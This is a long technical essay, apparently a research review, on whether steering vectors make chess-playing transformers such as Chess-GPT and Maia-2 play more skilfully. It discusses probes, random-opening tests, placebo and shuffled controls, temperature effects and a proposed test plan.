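Based on win rates, the 16-layer model is 147 rating points stronger than the 8-layer one from the normal starting position. After random moves the gap is only 13 points, which is within sampling error, and adding the vector widens it to 89. This also gives some support to the idea that both models imitate players well below their own ability after random moves. The difference in their abilities would then hardly matter until steering raised the level they imitate.

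Karvonen suggests that the larger model gained more because it has more latent ability, which its ordinary moves don't show. The 76-point difference between the two gains is well beyond sampling error. However, the gains also depend on the vector. With vectors derived from the probe, the 16-layer model gained 225 points, almost as many as before, but the 8-layer model gained only 98. A better vector might produce larger gains than those measured here.

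The size of the drop is harder to explain, as it was for the weakened models in normal games. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a model faithfully imitating weak players should score around 56% against Stockfish level 0, but Chess-GPT scored 16.7%. It may be imitating near-random moves, or the strange positions may be making it play worse in some other way.

### A probe with only two answers

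The probe was trained on ordinary games by weak and strong players, and it can only label a game as one or the other, even when the game resembles neither. It could therefore be detecting disorder rather than skill.

Let v be the probe's skill vector, so that v·x is positive when the probe answers "strong". If random openings shift the residual stream by an average amount δ, the score changes from v·x to

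v·(x + δ) = v·x + v·δ

If ordinary games score between −4 and +4, and a random opening shifts the score by v·δ = −8, then nearly every game with a random opening gets a negative score, whatever δ represents. This one shared shift could produce all 4,000 labels, so having that many adds little evidence that the shift is related to skill.

The 99.4% is also higher than expected for real weak players. The probe was right on 90.5% of ordinary games from the two groups, so it presumably labels about nine in ten weak players correctly. Random play is worse than almost any human play, which could explain the higher rate for games with random openings. The rate could also be higher because the probe measures how far a game departs from normal chess.

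It is also unclear what happened in these games after the random moves. A notebook in *chess_llm_interpretability* prepares a file called "rand_test_2", which may hold these games. According to the notebook's comments, such files generally come from matches between two copies of Stockfish or between Chess-GPT and Stockfish. The notebook keeps the first 356 characters of each game, or about 32 turns.

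If the probe read these records from turn 26, as it did in ordinary games, White had already played 15 turns since the random moves ended. If Chess-GPT was playing White, it probably played those turns badly, and the probe may have detected that weak play. If White was a strong engine, the early random moves must have affected the probe's label more than the 15 turns of good moves did. Reporting the labels separately by who played White would distinguish these cases.

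### Making the activations more ordinary

The improvement from steering has a similar ambiguity. Let o be the average state of the residual stream in ordinary games and r the average state after random openings. The direction back towards ordinary games is d = o − r. Adding αv moves the state along that direction by

α(v·d) / |d|

where |d| is the distance between the two averages. For example, with d = (3, 4), v = (2, 1) and α = 1, the state moves 10/5 = 2 units along a path 5 units long, or 40% of the way back.

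The probe result makes such a shift likely. Games with random openings lie towards the weak end of the probe's scale, so a vector pointing towards the strong end also points partly back towards ordinary games. If the model's later layers work poorly on unfamiliar states, steering could improve its moves by making those states more familiar, even if no layer uses the vector to set how well the model plays.

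This would also explain why the vector helped so little from the normal starting position, where the states are already familiar. The difference between gains of 23 and 232 points therefore fits both explanations.

Measuring how well the model tracks the board would help to show whether its play collapses because it is confused about the position or because it is imitating weak players. Imitating weak players still requires a good representation of the board, since they make legal moves too. In an online discussion of the results, a reader suggested checking how confident the board probe is after 20 random moves, and whether its confidence recovers as the game goes on. If the probe stayed as accurate as in ordinary games, confusion about the board would be an unlikely cause of the collapse. If its accuracy fell and steering restored it, the vector would be doing more than changing the skill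 level the model imitates.

### Whether random openings even out the score

The same reader's main objection was that 43.2% could be a good result for the steered model in games from random openings, and not a sign that the vector had failed to restore the model's full strength. Such openings might push every match towards 50%, for instance because one side often starts with a large advantage.

Suppose that random moves decide a share k of games in advance, equally often for each side, and that the model scores s in the rest. Its overall score is

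k/2 + (1 − k)s

If k were 20%, a fully recovered 16-layer model would score 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.696, or 65.7%, so part of the gap between 43.2% and 69.6% would come from the positions. A fully recovered 8-layer model would score 49.7%, almost the same as its normal 49.6%, so this effect can't account for its 31.3%.

A pull towards 50% can't push a score below 50%, so it doesn't explain why the unsteered models' scores fell to about 16%. It would also make the vector's effect look smaller than it is. With k at 20%, the 16-layer model would score 8.4% in the undecided games without steering and 41.5% with it, a gain of 356 rating points instead of 232.

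The reader proposed seeing how other chess programs fare after random openings. Karvonen replied with results from 5,000-game matches between different levels of Stockfish. The stronger level scored:

| Random moves | Level 2 against level 0 | Level 15 against level 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.2% | 65.5% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 72.8% |
| 40 | 77.9% | 67.5% |

Stockfish level 2's advantage did not shrink after 20 random moves, and it shrank by only about 35 rating points after 40. Chess-GPT lost 289 and 423 points, so losses of that size are not a general effect of random openings.

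The check is less conclusive about a pull towards 50%, because the stronger level played White in every game. Karvonen pointed out that a random position may favour whoever moves first. After ten random moves by each side, some pieces are probably unprotected, and White gets the first chance to take one, which could hide a pull towards 50%. Level 15's rise from 65.5% to 72.8% suggests that this happened, because such a pull alone would have lowered its score. Reversing the colours would remove the stronger level's first-move advantage. If Chess-GPT also always played White, as seems likely, moving first should have helped it too, so its collapse is more striking.

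The check also can't show why Chess-GPT's performance collapsed. Stockfish searches from the current position and doesn't use the earlier moves to estimate how strong the players are. Its search should also work about as well in strange positions as in familiar ones. Chess-GPT's play could depend both on the strength it infers from the earlier moves and on how familiar the position is.

A more informative comparison would use a neural network that takes only the current board as input. It could still play worse in unfamiliar positions, but not because the earlier moves looked weak. If it kept its strength after random openings, the game record would be the more likely cause of Chess-GPT's losses.

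### A smaller drop in another pair of models

*Exploring Mamba's Capabilities with Chess* reports a similar test on two models with 50 million parameters, a transformer and a Mamba model, which carries information in a running state instead of using attention. The opponent was a version of the engine lc0 slightly weaker than Stockfish level 0. After 20 random opening moves, the transformer's win rate fell from 71.2% to 42.4%, and the Mamba model's from 74.9% to 45.6%. These drops equal about 210 and 221 rating points, half the 16-layer Chess-GPT's loss. The program published with the models counts 20 moves for each side, so the random openings may have been twice as long as Karvonen's.

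*Exploring Mamba's Capabilities with Chess* attributes the smaller drop to a cleaner dataset and to training on Lichess games instead of Stockfish games. The second explanation is wrong, because the Chess-GPT models in Karvonen's matches were also trained on Lichess games.

The dataset did differ in that White won every game and was always rated at least 1300. A model trained on these games learns to play White like the eventual winner, and has few very weak players to imitate. If Chess-GPT's performance drops because it imitates weak players, such training should make the drop smaller.

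Another possible explanation is the choice of opponent. lc0 evaluates positions with a neural network, so strange positions may weaken it too, which would make the models appear to lose less strength than they did.

When the program inserted ten random moves at different points in the game, both models did worst when the moves came at the start, and better the later they came. This fits the weak-player explanation, because normal moves beforehand would give a model evidence of competent play. But a model that has played normally for 25 moves may also be winning already, and it has less of the game left in which to make mistakes.

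The project also tried steering with the difference between average activations in won and lost games. The results were mixed, with slight improvements in some scenarios. This vector probably represents who is ahead more than how well they play, so it provides little evidence about Karvonen's skill vector.

### Failure on unfamiliar positions without imitation

*Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) shows that a small chess model can do badly on unfamiliar positions even when it has no weak players to imitate. Its model, KinGPT, has 25 million parameters and works character by character, like the smaller Chess-GPT. KinGPT is trained to predict the best move from a single position, so it never sees a game record from which it could infer the players' strength.

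Tang trained one version on chess puzzles, one on positions from 1,050 games between full-strength Stockfish 18 and weakened copies of it, and one on both. The test consisted of 300 new puzzles with a forced checkmate in one, two or three moves, which together contain 600 positions:

| Training data | Training positions | Correct moves | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 13.3 million | 81.7% | 98.5% |
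| Engine games | 54,681 | 2.2% | 28.3% |
| Both | 13.4 million | 84.6% | 99.5% |

The version trained on engine games failed to make a legal move in most puzzle positions. This may be partly because the positions were unfamiliar and partly because this version had 244 times fewer training positions than the puzzle version. It also trained on about 12 times as many characters per position, which encourages a model to memorise positions instead of learning general rules. A version trained on millions of game positions would show how much of the failure came from the type of position.

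Chess-GPT learned from 16 million games, so there is no reason to expect it to fail this badly after random moves. Tang also didn't test random openings or steering. Still, the result makes it more plausible that some of Chess-GPT's sharp drop in performance comes from unfamiliar positions rather than imitation. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* doesn't settle whether the half of the performance that steering didn't restore reflects poor generalisation or ability that a better intervention would bring out.

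Tang also found that a large gain in one chess test can nearly disappear in another. The developers of ChessGPT, an unrelated model with 3 billion parameters, had reported that stating the evaluation of the position in the prompt raised its accuracy from 26.5% to 71.4%. On Tang's puzzles, the same kind of hint raised accuracy only from 27.9% to 30.5%, which is within the margin of error. Tang suspects that the puzzles' difficulty or the prompt's wording explains the difference. The gain from the skill vector could be just as sensitive to the test, and Karvonen's published results for randomised boards cover only one length of random opening and one opponent.

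## Controls that separate skill from other explanations

Karvonen's matches show that the skill vector changes how many games a model wins, but not that playing skill is the reason. Showing that would require control matches that change something other than skill, such as using a different vector of the same length or lowering the sampling temperature. Karvonen reports no such controls for the skill vector. They would be easy to run because the models and code are public, and the experiments in *chess_llm_interpretability* need less than 1 GB of graphics memory, according to its instructions.

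### Random vectors

Perhaps any vector of the right length would help on randomised boards, for example by moving the model out of an unusual state. An experimenter could test this by adding other vectors of the same length at the same layers and repeating the matches. If only length matters, these vectors should also raise the 16-layer model's win rate from 16.7% to near 43.2%, but if direction matters, the win rate should stay near 16.7% or fall.

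A vector of 512 random numbers is a weak control because its cosine similarity with any given direction is typically about 1/√512, or 0.044. Adding it therefore moves the state along a direction the model uses by only about 4% of the vector's length. Consistent with this, Davis and colleagues found that random vectors almost never changed a chess model's first choice of move. Steering random features in Maia-2 raised best-move accuracy at the lowest ratings only from 14.4% to 16.3%, while Jiao and colleagues reached 42.7% by steering relevant features.

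Shuffling the labels gives a harder comparison. The experimenter randomly splits the 4,000 games used to build the skill vector into two groups, ignoring the ratings, and subtracts one group's average activations from the other's. The resulting vector reflects only sampling noise, but it lies along directions in which real games differ, and the model is more likely to use those directions. The experimenter then scales it up to the skill vector's length. If the skill vector were no better than 19 shuffled vectors, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first among the 20.

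### Placebo vectors

A vector that outperforms random ones may still work through a property other than the one it is named after. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, shows how this can happen. The researchers computed a direction by taking the average difference between the model's activations in positions with and without a piece pinned to its king. Moving the activations along this direction changed the model's estimate of who was winning.

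They then tried a placebo direction for a broader concept, a king and a long-range piece (a bishop, rook or queen) standing on the same line. This alignment occurs in every pin, but also in many positions without one. At the same size, the placebo had a larger effect than the pin direction, although the two directions were nearly at right angles. The change in the model's estimate is therefore poor evidence that the model uses pins in particular.

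The researchers also scored each legal move separately. Steering often pushed the model's estimate of the winning chances into a different range but rarely changed the recommended move. They conclude that probe accuracy, comparisons with random directions and shifts in the estimate can each overstate a vector's influence on behaviour.

*Fork around and find out part 3* describes a similar correction in Maia-3. Earlier interventions had suggested that one attention head detected knight forks, moves that attack two pieces at once, but more carefully designed probes showed that the head mostly suppresses pointless knight moves.

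Chess-GPT's win rates avoid one of these problems because they depend on the moves the model plays, but they don't rule out a placebo effect. Good placebos for skill would be other properties that the model represents and that differ between strong and weak players' games. One such property could be being ahead. An experimenter could build a vector for it from games between equally rated players, subtracting the model's activations in games where White is behind at turn 26 from those in games where White is ahead. If adding this vector restored as much strength as the skill vector does, there would be little reason to attribute the skill vector's effect to skill. If adding it had no effect, being ahead would be ruled out as an explanation.

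On randomised boards, the vector may work by making unusual activations look more ordinary. To test this, the experimenter can remove the part of the skill vector that lies along d, the direction from the average state after random openings to the average state in ordinary games:

v′ = v − (v·d / d·d) d

With v = (2, 1) and d = (3, 4), v·d is 10 and d·d is 25, so v′ = (2, 1) − 0.4 × (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6). Adding v′ moves the state no closer to ordinary games along d. If it still improved play, restoring familiarity could not be the vector's only effect. A failure to improve play would be harder to interpret. Random openings also resemble weak play, so removing d could remove much of the model's representation of skill.

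Nobody appears to have published either kind of control for Chess-GPT's skill vector.

### Choosing the settings on separate data

Karvonen reports the best settings he found, so some of their success may be due to luck. In new games with the same settings, most of the gain should remain if it is real, while the win rate should return to the unsteered level if the gain came from selection.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used a procedure of this kind on the network behind the engine Leela Chess Zero. They had found that its middle layers often solve a puzzle, but the final layers then replace the solution with a safer move. To test whether a preference for safety was responsible, they steered the network against it. They derived their steering vectors from gradients, which give the direction in activation space that most increases the network's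 preference for moves with a certain effect, such as reducing the opponent's threats. They calculated these gradients on positions from general play, separate from the puzzles.

For each concept and layer, the study tested 12 strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. It picked the best strength on a random half of 10,000 puzzles, scored it on the other half, and repeated this for 200 random splits. Fifty random vectors went through the same procedure, because a tuned vector would have an unfair advantage over a control tested at only one strength.

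Steering the network at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats had the largest effect, raising the share of held-out puzzles it solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. For three of the four safety-related concepts, steering improved the solve rate at every layer and did far better than the random vectors.

When Sandmann and colleagues picked the best strength on all the puzzles, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. That is a net gain of 3.9 percentage points, compared with 3.8 on held-out puzzles. Choosing the strength on the test data would hardly have mattered here, because the effect was large and there were only 12 strengths to choose from. The held-out procedure didn't cover the choice of layer and concept, though, as the pair behind the 92.4% was the best of many combinations scored on the held-out halves.

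The chosen setting also recovered 71.7% of a separate set of 8,648 puzzles that the network had solved in a middle layer and then got wrong. This figure can't show any harm from steering, because the unsteered network fails every puzzle in the set.

Selection could matter more for Chess-GPT's small gain from the normal starting position. Suppose the settings Karvonen tried had true effects that averaged zero and varied with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. A match of 5,000 games measures each setting's win rate with a standard error of about 0.65 points. If the error in the unsteered score is ignored, a setting with a measured gain of 2.7 points would on average have a true gain of

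2.7 × 1² / (1² + 0.65²) = 1.9 points

That amounts to 16 rating points instead of 23, and confirming it would take about 9,000 new games for each version. On randomised boards, the gain of 26.5 points should stay almost the same. Karvonen doesn't report a separate set of games for either case.

### Lower temperature

Steering might also help by making the model's choices less random, as lowering the sampling temperature does. A temperature of τ changes each probability p to a value proportional to p^(1/τ). If three moves have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 turns them into 78%, 20% and 2%.

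This alone can improve play considerably. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that their model trained on players below 1000 had played against Stockfish level 1. They used Stockfish to score the moves the model would choose in those positions at different temperatures:

| Temperature | Best move | One of the best three | One of the best five | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 37.8% |
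| 0.75 | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% | 38.8% |
| 0.001 | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% | 39.9% |

In Sandmann and colleagues' tournaments, Leela's network had a rating of 2268 when it always played its top move and 1367 at a temperature of 1. The two ratings may not be on exactly the same scale, but the difference is far larger than any gain from the skill vector.

But changing the temperature only sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities without changing their order, so a model that always picks its most probable character will still pick the same one. Karvonen's matches probably used a temperature near zero. If so, a change in randomness can't explain either the gain from adding the vector or the loss from subtracting it.

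A direct test is to play the steered and unsteered models at sampling temperatures of both 0.001 and 1. If steering only reduces randomness, it should help at 1 but not at 0.001. If it changes which moves the model ranks highest, it should help at both.

A drop in randomness would be consistent with the skill explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that, in common positions, moves varied less in games from a pool of players rated up to 1500 than in games from pools capped at 1300 or 1000. A model that shifts towards imitating stronger players should therefore become somewhat more predictable.

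Positions where weak players agree on a bad move separate the explanations better. Suppose the unsteered model assigns a 50% probability to capturing a pawn that is a trap and spreads the rest over several sound moves. Sharpening would raise the probability of the capture, while a vector that makes the model imitate stronger players should lower it.

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, used similar reasoning on Maia-3. That model represents a player's rating k as a point on a straight line between two learned vectors:

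e = γ × e_weak + (1 − γ) × e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

Raising the rating by 500 adds a tenth of the difference between e_strong and e_weak, much as steering adds a multiple of a skill vector. Litman removed each of the model's 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much a given move's score changed. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the heads that mattered most for forks were on average 0.5 to 0.9 layers deeper.

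At higher ratings, the computation moved deeper even for moves that became less likely. The best alternative to the fork fell from a probability of 13–15% to 6–9%, and its computation moved 0.22 to 0.29 layers deeper. Moves that left a piece unprotected also became less likely, and their computation moved 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper. The model's growing confidence in strong moves was therefore not the cause, since it would have shifted these moves the other way or not at all. A test of the skill vector could likewise focus on moves that strong players choose less often than weak players do.

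### Rebuilding the vector from matched games

The skill vector may carry openings, time controls and other things that accompany strong play. To remove them, an experimenter can compare only games that share these properties. The games are sorted into classes, such as five-minute games with the Sicilian Defence, and the vector is a weighted average of the differences within each class:

v_matched = Σ w_k × (μ_strong,k − μ_weak,k)

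Here μ_strong,k and μ_weak,k are the average activations of strong and weak players' games in class k, and w_k is the weight of that class. Suppose the Sicilian raises one number in the residual stream by 5, and that 40% of strong players' games and 20% of weak players' games use it. The Sicilian then adds 0.4 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 1 to the plain difference between the groups. It adds nothing to the matched difference, because within each class it affects the number equally for strong and weak players.

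If the original vector worked mainly through openings or time controls, the matched vector should produce a smaller gain at the same length. If the original worked through skill, the matched vector's gain should be as large or larger, because less of its length would represent other properties.

Game length is a less likely alternative explanation than openings. Karvonen measured every game at about the same turns, and the model's state at turn 26 depends only on the text so far. That state can reflect a game's eventual length only through what has already happened, such as a lead that will soon end the game.

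Differences in notation could explain part of a skill vector. Yusuf's *Checking out models* describes tests of the 8-layer Chess-GPT by a team at a research bootcamp. When the king was in check, 99.3% of the model's moves were legal, but only 57.6% were after the team deleted the "+" signs that mark checks in the game record. Removing the "x" that marks captures lowered the legal move rate from 99.1% to 89.6%. The model evidently relies on these symbols instead of working everything out from the pieces. If strong and weak players give check or capture at different rates, the skill vector will include some of the model's response to the symbols. Matching the games on the number of each symbol would remove most of that difference.

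The data should allow a fair amount of matching. About 110,000 games passed the filter in the released code, so the top and bottom sixths contain roughly 18,000 each, and computing the vector takes only a few thousand. But matching on everything would be a mistake. If the groups had to have equal material and equal evaluations at turn 26, the weak group would be mostly weak players having an unusually good game. The difference between the groups would shrink, and a larger share of the vector would be noise.

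Opponent strength is harder to match than the opening. If strong and weak White players all faced 1800-rated opponents, the strong ones would usually be ahead by turn 26 and the weak ones behind. Matching only on opponent strength would therefore mix more of the model's representation of being ahead into the skill vector. Nobody appears to have published a matched version of the vector.

### Weak play or damage

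Testing how well the weakened model predicts real weak players' moves could help show whether it is imitating them or is just damaged. The test needs a suitable comparison, because any change that makes the model's move choices less precise might bring them a little closer to weak play.

An experimenter could weaken the 16-layer model to the same 11.9% win rate in three ways: by subtracting the skill vector, by adding a shuffled-label vector at a larger scale, and by raising the temperature. Each version would then predict the moves in games by players rated about 1100. If subtracting the skill vector makes the model imitate weaker players, that version should give these players' moves the highest average probability. If subtracting the vector only damages the model, that version should predict the moves no better than the other two.

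The model's errors are informative as well as its predictions. Gouverneur, in *Chess-GPT*, reports on a related model that two students at the Swedish university KTH trained on 16 million Lichess games, with each move as a single symbol. The evaluation measured how many centipawns each player's moves lost:

| Player | Median loss | Blunders |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 11 | 14% |
| Humans in the dataset | 16 | 11% |
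| Stockfish level 0 | 24 | 14% |

The model's typical move was better than a human's, but it blundered more often. Damage to Chess-GPT could produce an exaggerated version of this pattern. If Chess-GPT occasionally lost track of a piece, its typical moves would stay good while its blunder rate rose. Real weak players probably blunder more and also play worse typical moves.

Gouverneur also compared how often each player made particular moves, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of frequencies are identical and rises as they overlap less. The divergence was 0.26 between the model and humans but 0.14 between Stockfish and humans, so a model trained only on human games can have an unhumanlike style even without steering. A mismatch between a weakened Chess-GPT and weak humans would therefore prove damage only if the unsteered model resembled average humans more closely.

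These divergences come from 100 games per player. Two separate samples of human games would also differ somewhat, and measuring that difference would show how much of the 0.26 is sampling noise. Part of it could also reflect temperature, since a model that always plays its most probable move will use a narrower range of moves than a group of human players.

Karvonen's steering results include neither centipawn losses nor predictions of weak players' moves, and no later work appears to have added them.

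### Scoring single moves

Several of these tests compare moves in fixed positions instead of full games. The model receives the same game records with and without the vector, and a strong engine scores the moves it chooses. The results don't depend on which mistakes the opponent makes, and they show where in the game the vector helps.

They are also more precise, because each position serves as its own control. In the Leela experiment, steering changed the outcome of 648 puzzles, with 519 gains and 129 losses. If steering had no real effect, gains and losses would be about equally common, and the difference between them would have a standard error of about √648, or 25. The actual difference was 390, about 15 standard errors. If the steered and unsteered networks had been tested on separate sets of 10,000 puzzles each, the same gain would have been only about 9 standard errors.

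An experimenter should record both the move probabilities and the model's first choice, because steering can change the first without changing the second. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, measured how steering features in another Leela network changed the probability of a move. In one position, the network gave 35.8% to a pawn capture and 28.8% to a queen move that delivers checkmate. Shifting four percentage points from the capture to the mate would change the network's first choice and win the game. The same shift to a move with a probability of 5% would usually make no difference to a model that always plays its most probable move.

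Single-move scores can't replace match results. The performance difference lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, relates the two exactly. Each move the steered model makes changes the expected result if the unsteered model were to play the rest of the game. The sum of these changes over a game, averaged across games, equals the gain in match score. The 16-layer model's gain of 2.7 percentage points is therefore about 0.07 percentage points per move in a 40-move game.

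Engine scores don't satisfy this equation, because they assume strong play for the rest of the game, whereas weak players soon lose much of the advantage they gain from a good move. Zhang and colleagues based their analysis of temperature on the lemma, but their improvement of 2.15 percentage points per move would add up to 82 points over a game of average length. The true gain must be less than 50 points, since they expected the model to lose more games than it won even at the low temperature.

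Results also depend on which positions the test includes. Among the puzzles that Leela's network solved and then got wrong, 57% involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of those it solved. Steering the network away from caution helps with such puzzles, but could make it lose games where caution is right. Chess-GPT needs a full game record for each position, and a fixed record leaves out feedback from the model's own moves.

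### Independent reruns

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an independent rerun of the skill-vector matches. The evidence still comes from two models, both trained on the same data by the researcher who steered them.

Others have repeated different parts of the work. Davis and colleagues edited the board representation of a separately trained chess model and got results close to Karvonen's. The bootcamp team that Yusuf describes studied how the original 8-layer model handles checks. After they trained it further on 10,000 games without "+" signs, its legal move rate in unmarked checks rose from 57.6% to 92.2%. This experiment tested how the model reads notation and did not test the skill vector.

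The KTH project is the closest to a replication of Karvonen's training. Its larger model, with 16 layers and 52 million parameters, scored 36% against Stockfish level 0 over 1,000 games, while Karvonen's scored 64%. This is a difference of about 200 rating points between models of similar size trained on similar data. Gouverneur doesn't explain the difference, although the different way of encoding moves is an obvious possible cause. The students didn't extract a skill vector.

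Their model would be a good one to test steering on, to see whether the effect holds with a new training run and a different encoding. It writes each move as a single symbol, so steering would also apply to the whole move instead of changing the model's state partway through writing it.

### A test plan

The following conditions would cover all five rival explanations for the 16-layer model. "Random start" means a randomised board, and every condition should use the same set of random openings.

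| Condition | Games from normal start | Games from random start |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Skill vector | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Skill vector from matched games | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Four placebo vectors | 5,000 each | 1,000 each |
| 19 shuffled-label vectors | None | 500 each |
| Temperature 1, with and without the skill vector | 5,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Three weakened versions with equal win rates | 1,000 each | None |

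The placebo vectors could represent being ahead, the number of pieces left, the opening and the time control. All conditions would use a temperature of 0.001, except the two at temperature 1 and the version weakened by raising the temperature.

Before the matches, the experimenter tests each of the 25 strengthening vectors at the same five scales on 2,000 game records, half of them with random openings. The experimenter then fixes each vector's scale at the one with the best average move score. The tests take 250,000 moves, about as many as in 6,000 games.

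For every match, the experimenter records the score, the legal move rate, the number of games lost through illegal moves and the number that reach turn 90. Each version also chooses moves in another 20,000 game records, drawn equally from weak, average and strong players. Here the experimenter measures the version's first choice, the probability it gives to the human's move, its median centipawn loss and its blunder rate.

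The matches come to 93,500 games, about half as many again as the 60,000 or so behind Karvonen's results.

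## Whether the vector adds ability or changes how existing ability is used

Even if every control indicated that a higher win rate came from more skillful play, there would be two possible explanations. The vector may add ability, for example by letting the model detect that a knight is about to attack its king and queen at once. Or the model may have already detected such threats without the vector but not acted on them, because it was imitating weak players who would have missed them. In that case, the vector changes how the model uses ability it already had.

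### What a fixed vector can contribute

The vector consists of the same 512 numbers in every position, so it can't encode facts about a particular game, such as whether the bishop on c4 is unprotected. The model's own weights have to compute those facts from the moves. The vector therefore doesn't bring in new chess knowledge. It could still add ability in one sense, because the weights might perform some calculations only when the residual stream indicates strong players.

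The layers Karvonen chose narrow the possibilities further. In the 16-layer model, he adds the strengthening vector only at layer 11. For a given game record, layers 0–10 compute the same thing with and without it, so any extra calculation has to happen in the last few layers. In the 8-layer model, he adds the vector at layer 4, just before the layer where probes identify the contents of the squares most accurately, so it could also affect how the model completes its representation of the board.

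Match results can't show whether a vector adds ability or changes how existing ability is used, because a score depends only on the moves. One model might fail to detect an attack on its queen, while another detects it but imitates a player who would miss it. Both would lose the queen, and a vector that made both save it would improve their results equally. Chess-GPT's partial recovery on randomised boards is ambiguous in the same way.

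Telling the two explanations apart requires examining a model's activations while it plays weakly. If the model still represents the attack internally, a simple classifier should detect it from the activations, and a limited change to the step that turns activations into moves should produce the right move. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao et al.) tested both predictions on Maia-2.

### Maia-2 and the choice of positions

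Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, trained a single network of 23 million parameters on 169 million Lichess games to predict human moves at all levels. A convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, first processes the board. Two transformer blocks then combine the result with the ratings of the player to move and the opponent. Each of 11 rating categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, has its own learned vector e. The ratings act on the queries, the numbers that determine what attention looks for:

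q′ = q + W(e_own, e_opponent)

Here W is a learned matrix applied to the two vectors joined end to end. The added term doesn't depend on the position, so changing the rating resembles adding a skill vector inside the attention calculation. Changing the player's own rating changes the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, and changing the opponent's rating changes it in up to 6%.

For *Playing Dumb*, Jiao and colleagues raised the ratings given to Maia-2, keeping both players in the same rating category. In about 2.28 million positions, Maia-2 switched just once, from a worse move to the engine's best move. They kept the 1.15 million positions in which the worse move was a blunder.

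This selection makes the question precise, because Maia-2 can find the best move in every position at its top rating setting. It also exaggerates the effect of the rating, because accuracy is 0% in the lowest category and 100% in the highest by construction. The 14.4% that Jiao and colleagues report for ratings below 1200 is the average of that 0% and about 29% for the 1100s. The selection also leaves out positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at every rating, where the knowledge may be missing.

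### Is the knowledge still there?

Jiao and colleagues defined 172 yes-or-no concepts that a program can check from the board alone. Of these, 128 ask whether the piece on a given square has more attackers than defenders. The others include forks, pins, threats to the queen and structural features such as having two bishops. In 93.6% of the selected positions, Maia-2's strong move deals with at least one of these concepts that its weak move does not.

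They trained a separate linear probe for each concept at each rating, using equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so guessing would be 50% accurate. Average accuracy was 96.0% after the first transformer block and 95.9% after the second. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across ratings was only 0.57 percentage points.

Using a separate probe for each rating could hide a difference, since the information might be in a different place at each rating. Jiao and colleagues therefore applied the probes to ratings they hadn't been trained on. Accuracy fell by only about 0.4 points on average. Even probes trained at the highest rating and applied at the lowest were right about 93% of the time. The rating changes the activations, but most of the information about these concepts stays in the same place.

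Maia-2's design makes this result less surprising. Its convolutional network never receives the ratings, and the residual stream carries that network's output through both blocks. If the convolutional network already computes which pieces are under attack, a low rating would have to erase that information to make the probes fail. Chess-GPT instead develops its estimates of the board and of the players' strength in overlapping layers, so an estimate that the players are weak could in principle interfere with its tracking of the pieces.

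### Recovering strong moves at low ratings

A model can represent a threat without being able to act on it. To test for this, Jiao and colleagues retrained only Maia-2's output layer, separately for each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions. This layer turns a final list of 1,024 numbers into a score for each move and contains 8.2% of the model's parameters. They trained each version to choose the move that Maia-2 itself chooses at its highest rating.

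In a second experiment they left all the weights alone and amplified features associated with the concept, using a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. As a control they amplified random features. Best-move accuracy on positions held out from training was:

| Rating | Unchanged | Random features | Concept features | New output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
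| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The new output layers closed 91% of the original gap between the lowest and highest bands in the table, while amplifying concept features closed 38%. At ratings where Maia-2 originally chose wrongly, the new layers also reduced the share of blunders from 52.5% to 8.0% and the average loss from 225 centipawns to 62.

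An output layer trained at every rating might learn a special correction for low-rating activations, so Jiao and colleagues trained another set on activations from the highest rating alone. These layers still reached 80.0% at ratings below 1200. The low-rating activations must therefore contain most of what is needed to choose the strong move, in much the same form as the high-rating activations.

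The original output layer is also the same at every rating, so the cause of the weak moves must already be present in the 1,024 numbers it receives. As a simplified picture, let those numbers be t + r, where t represents the threat and r is the effect of a low rating. A move's score under the original weights w is

w·(t + r) = w·t + w·r

If w·r is strongly negative for the move that meets the threat, the network plays a different move. Retraining can change the weights to w′, with w′·r close to zero. Steering could have the same effect without changing w, by subtracting r from the activations. The skill vector would then work by removing whatever suppresses the good move.

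Amplifying features is closer to steering, but it can only strengthen features that are already active. Jiao and colleagues multiplied each chosen feature by a factor between 2 and 20, which leaves a feature with a value of zero unchanged. Average probe accuracy changed by 0.86 percentage points, so the better moves didn't come from a much clearer representation of the concepts. Unlike amplification, adding a skill vector changes the activations even when no relevant feature is active.

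### What the experiments leave open

The new output layers had a considerable advantage because each one handled only positions in which a known concept decided the best move. This is like telling a player that one of their pieces is in danger and then asking for a move. In a real game, the player has to notice which of many features matters. When Jiao and colleagues applied the new layers to positions involving other concepts, the layers did worse on average than the original layer at every rating from 1200 up.

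So none of these layers makes Maia-2 a stronger player in general, and neither do the amplified features, which the experimenters chose to suit each concept. A skill vector isn't chosen to suit each concept and has to work in every position of a game. Jiao and colleagues played no matches, so their results don't show how many rating points Maia-2 would gain from its unused knowledge.

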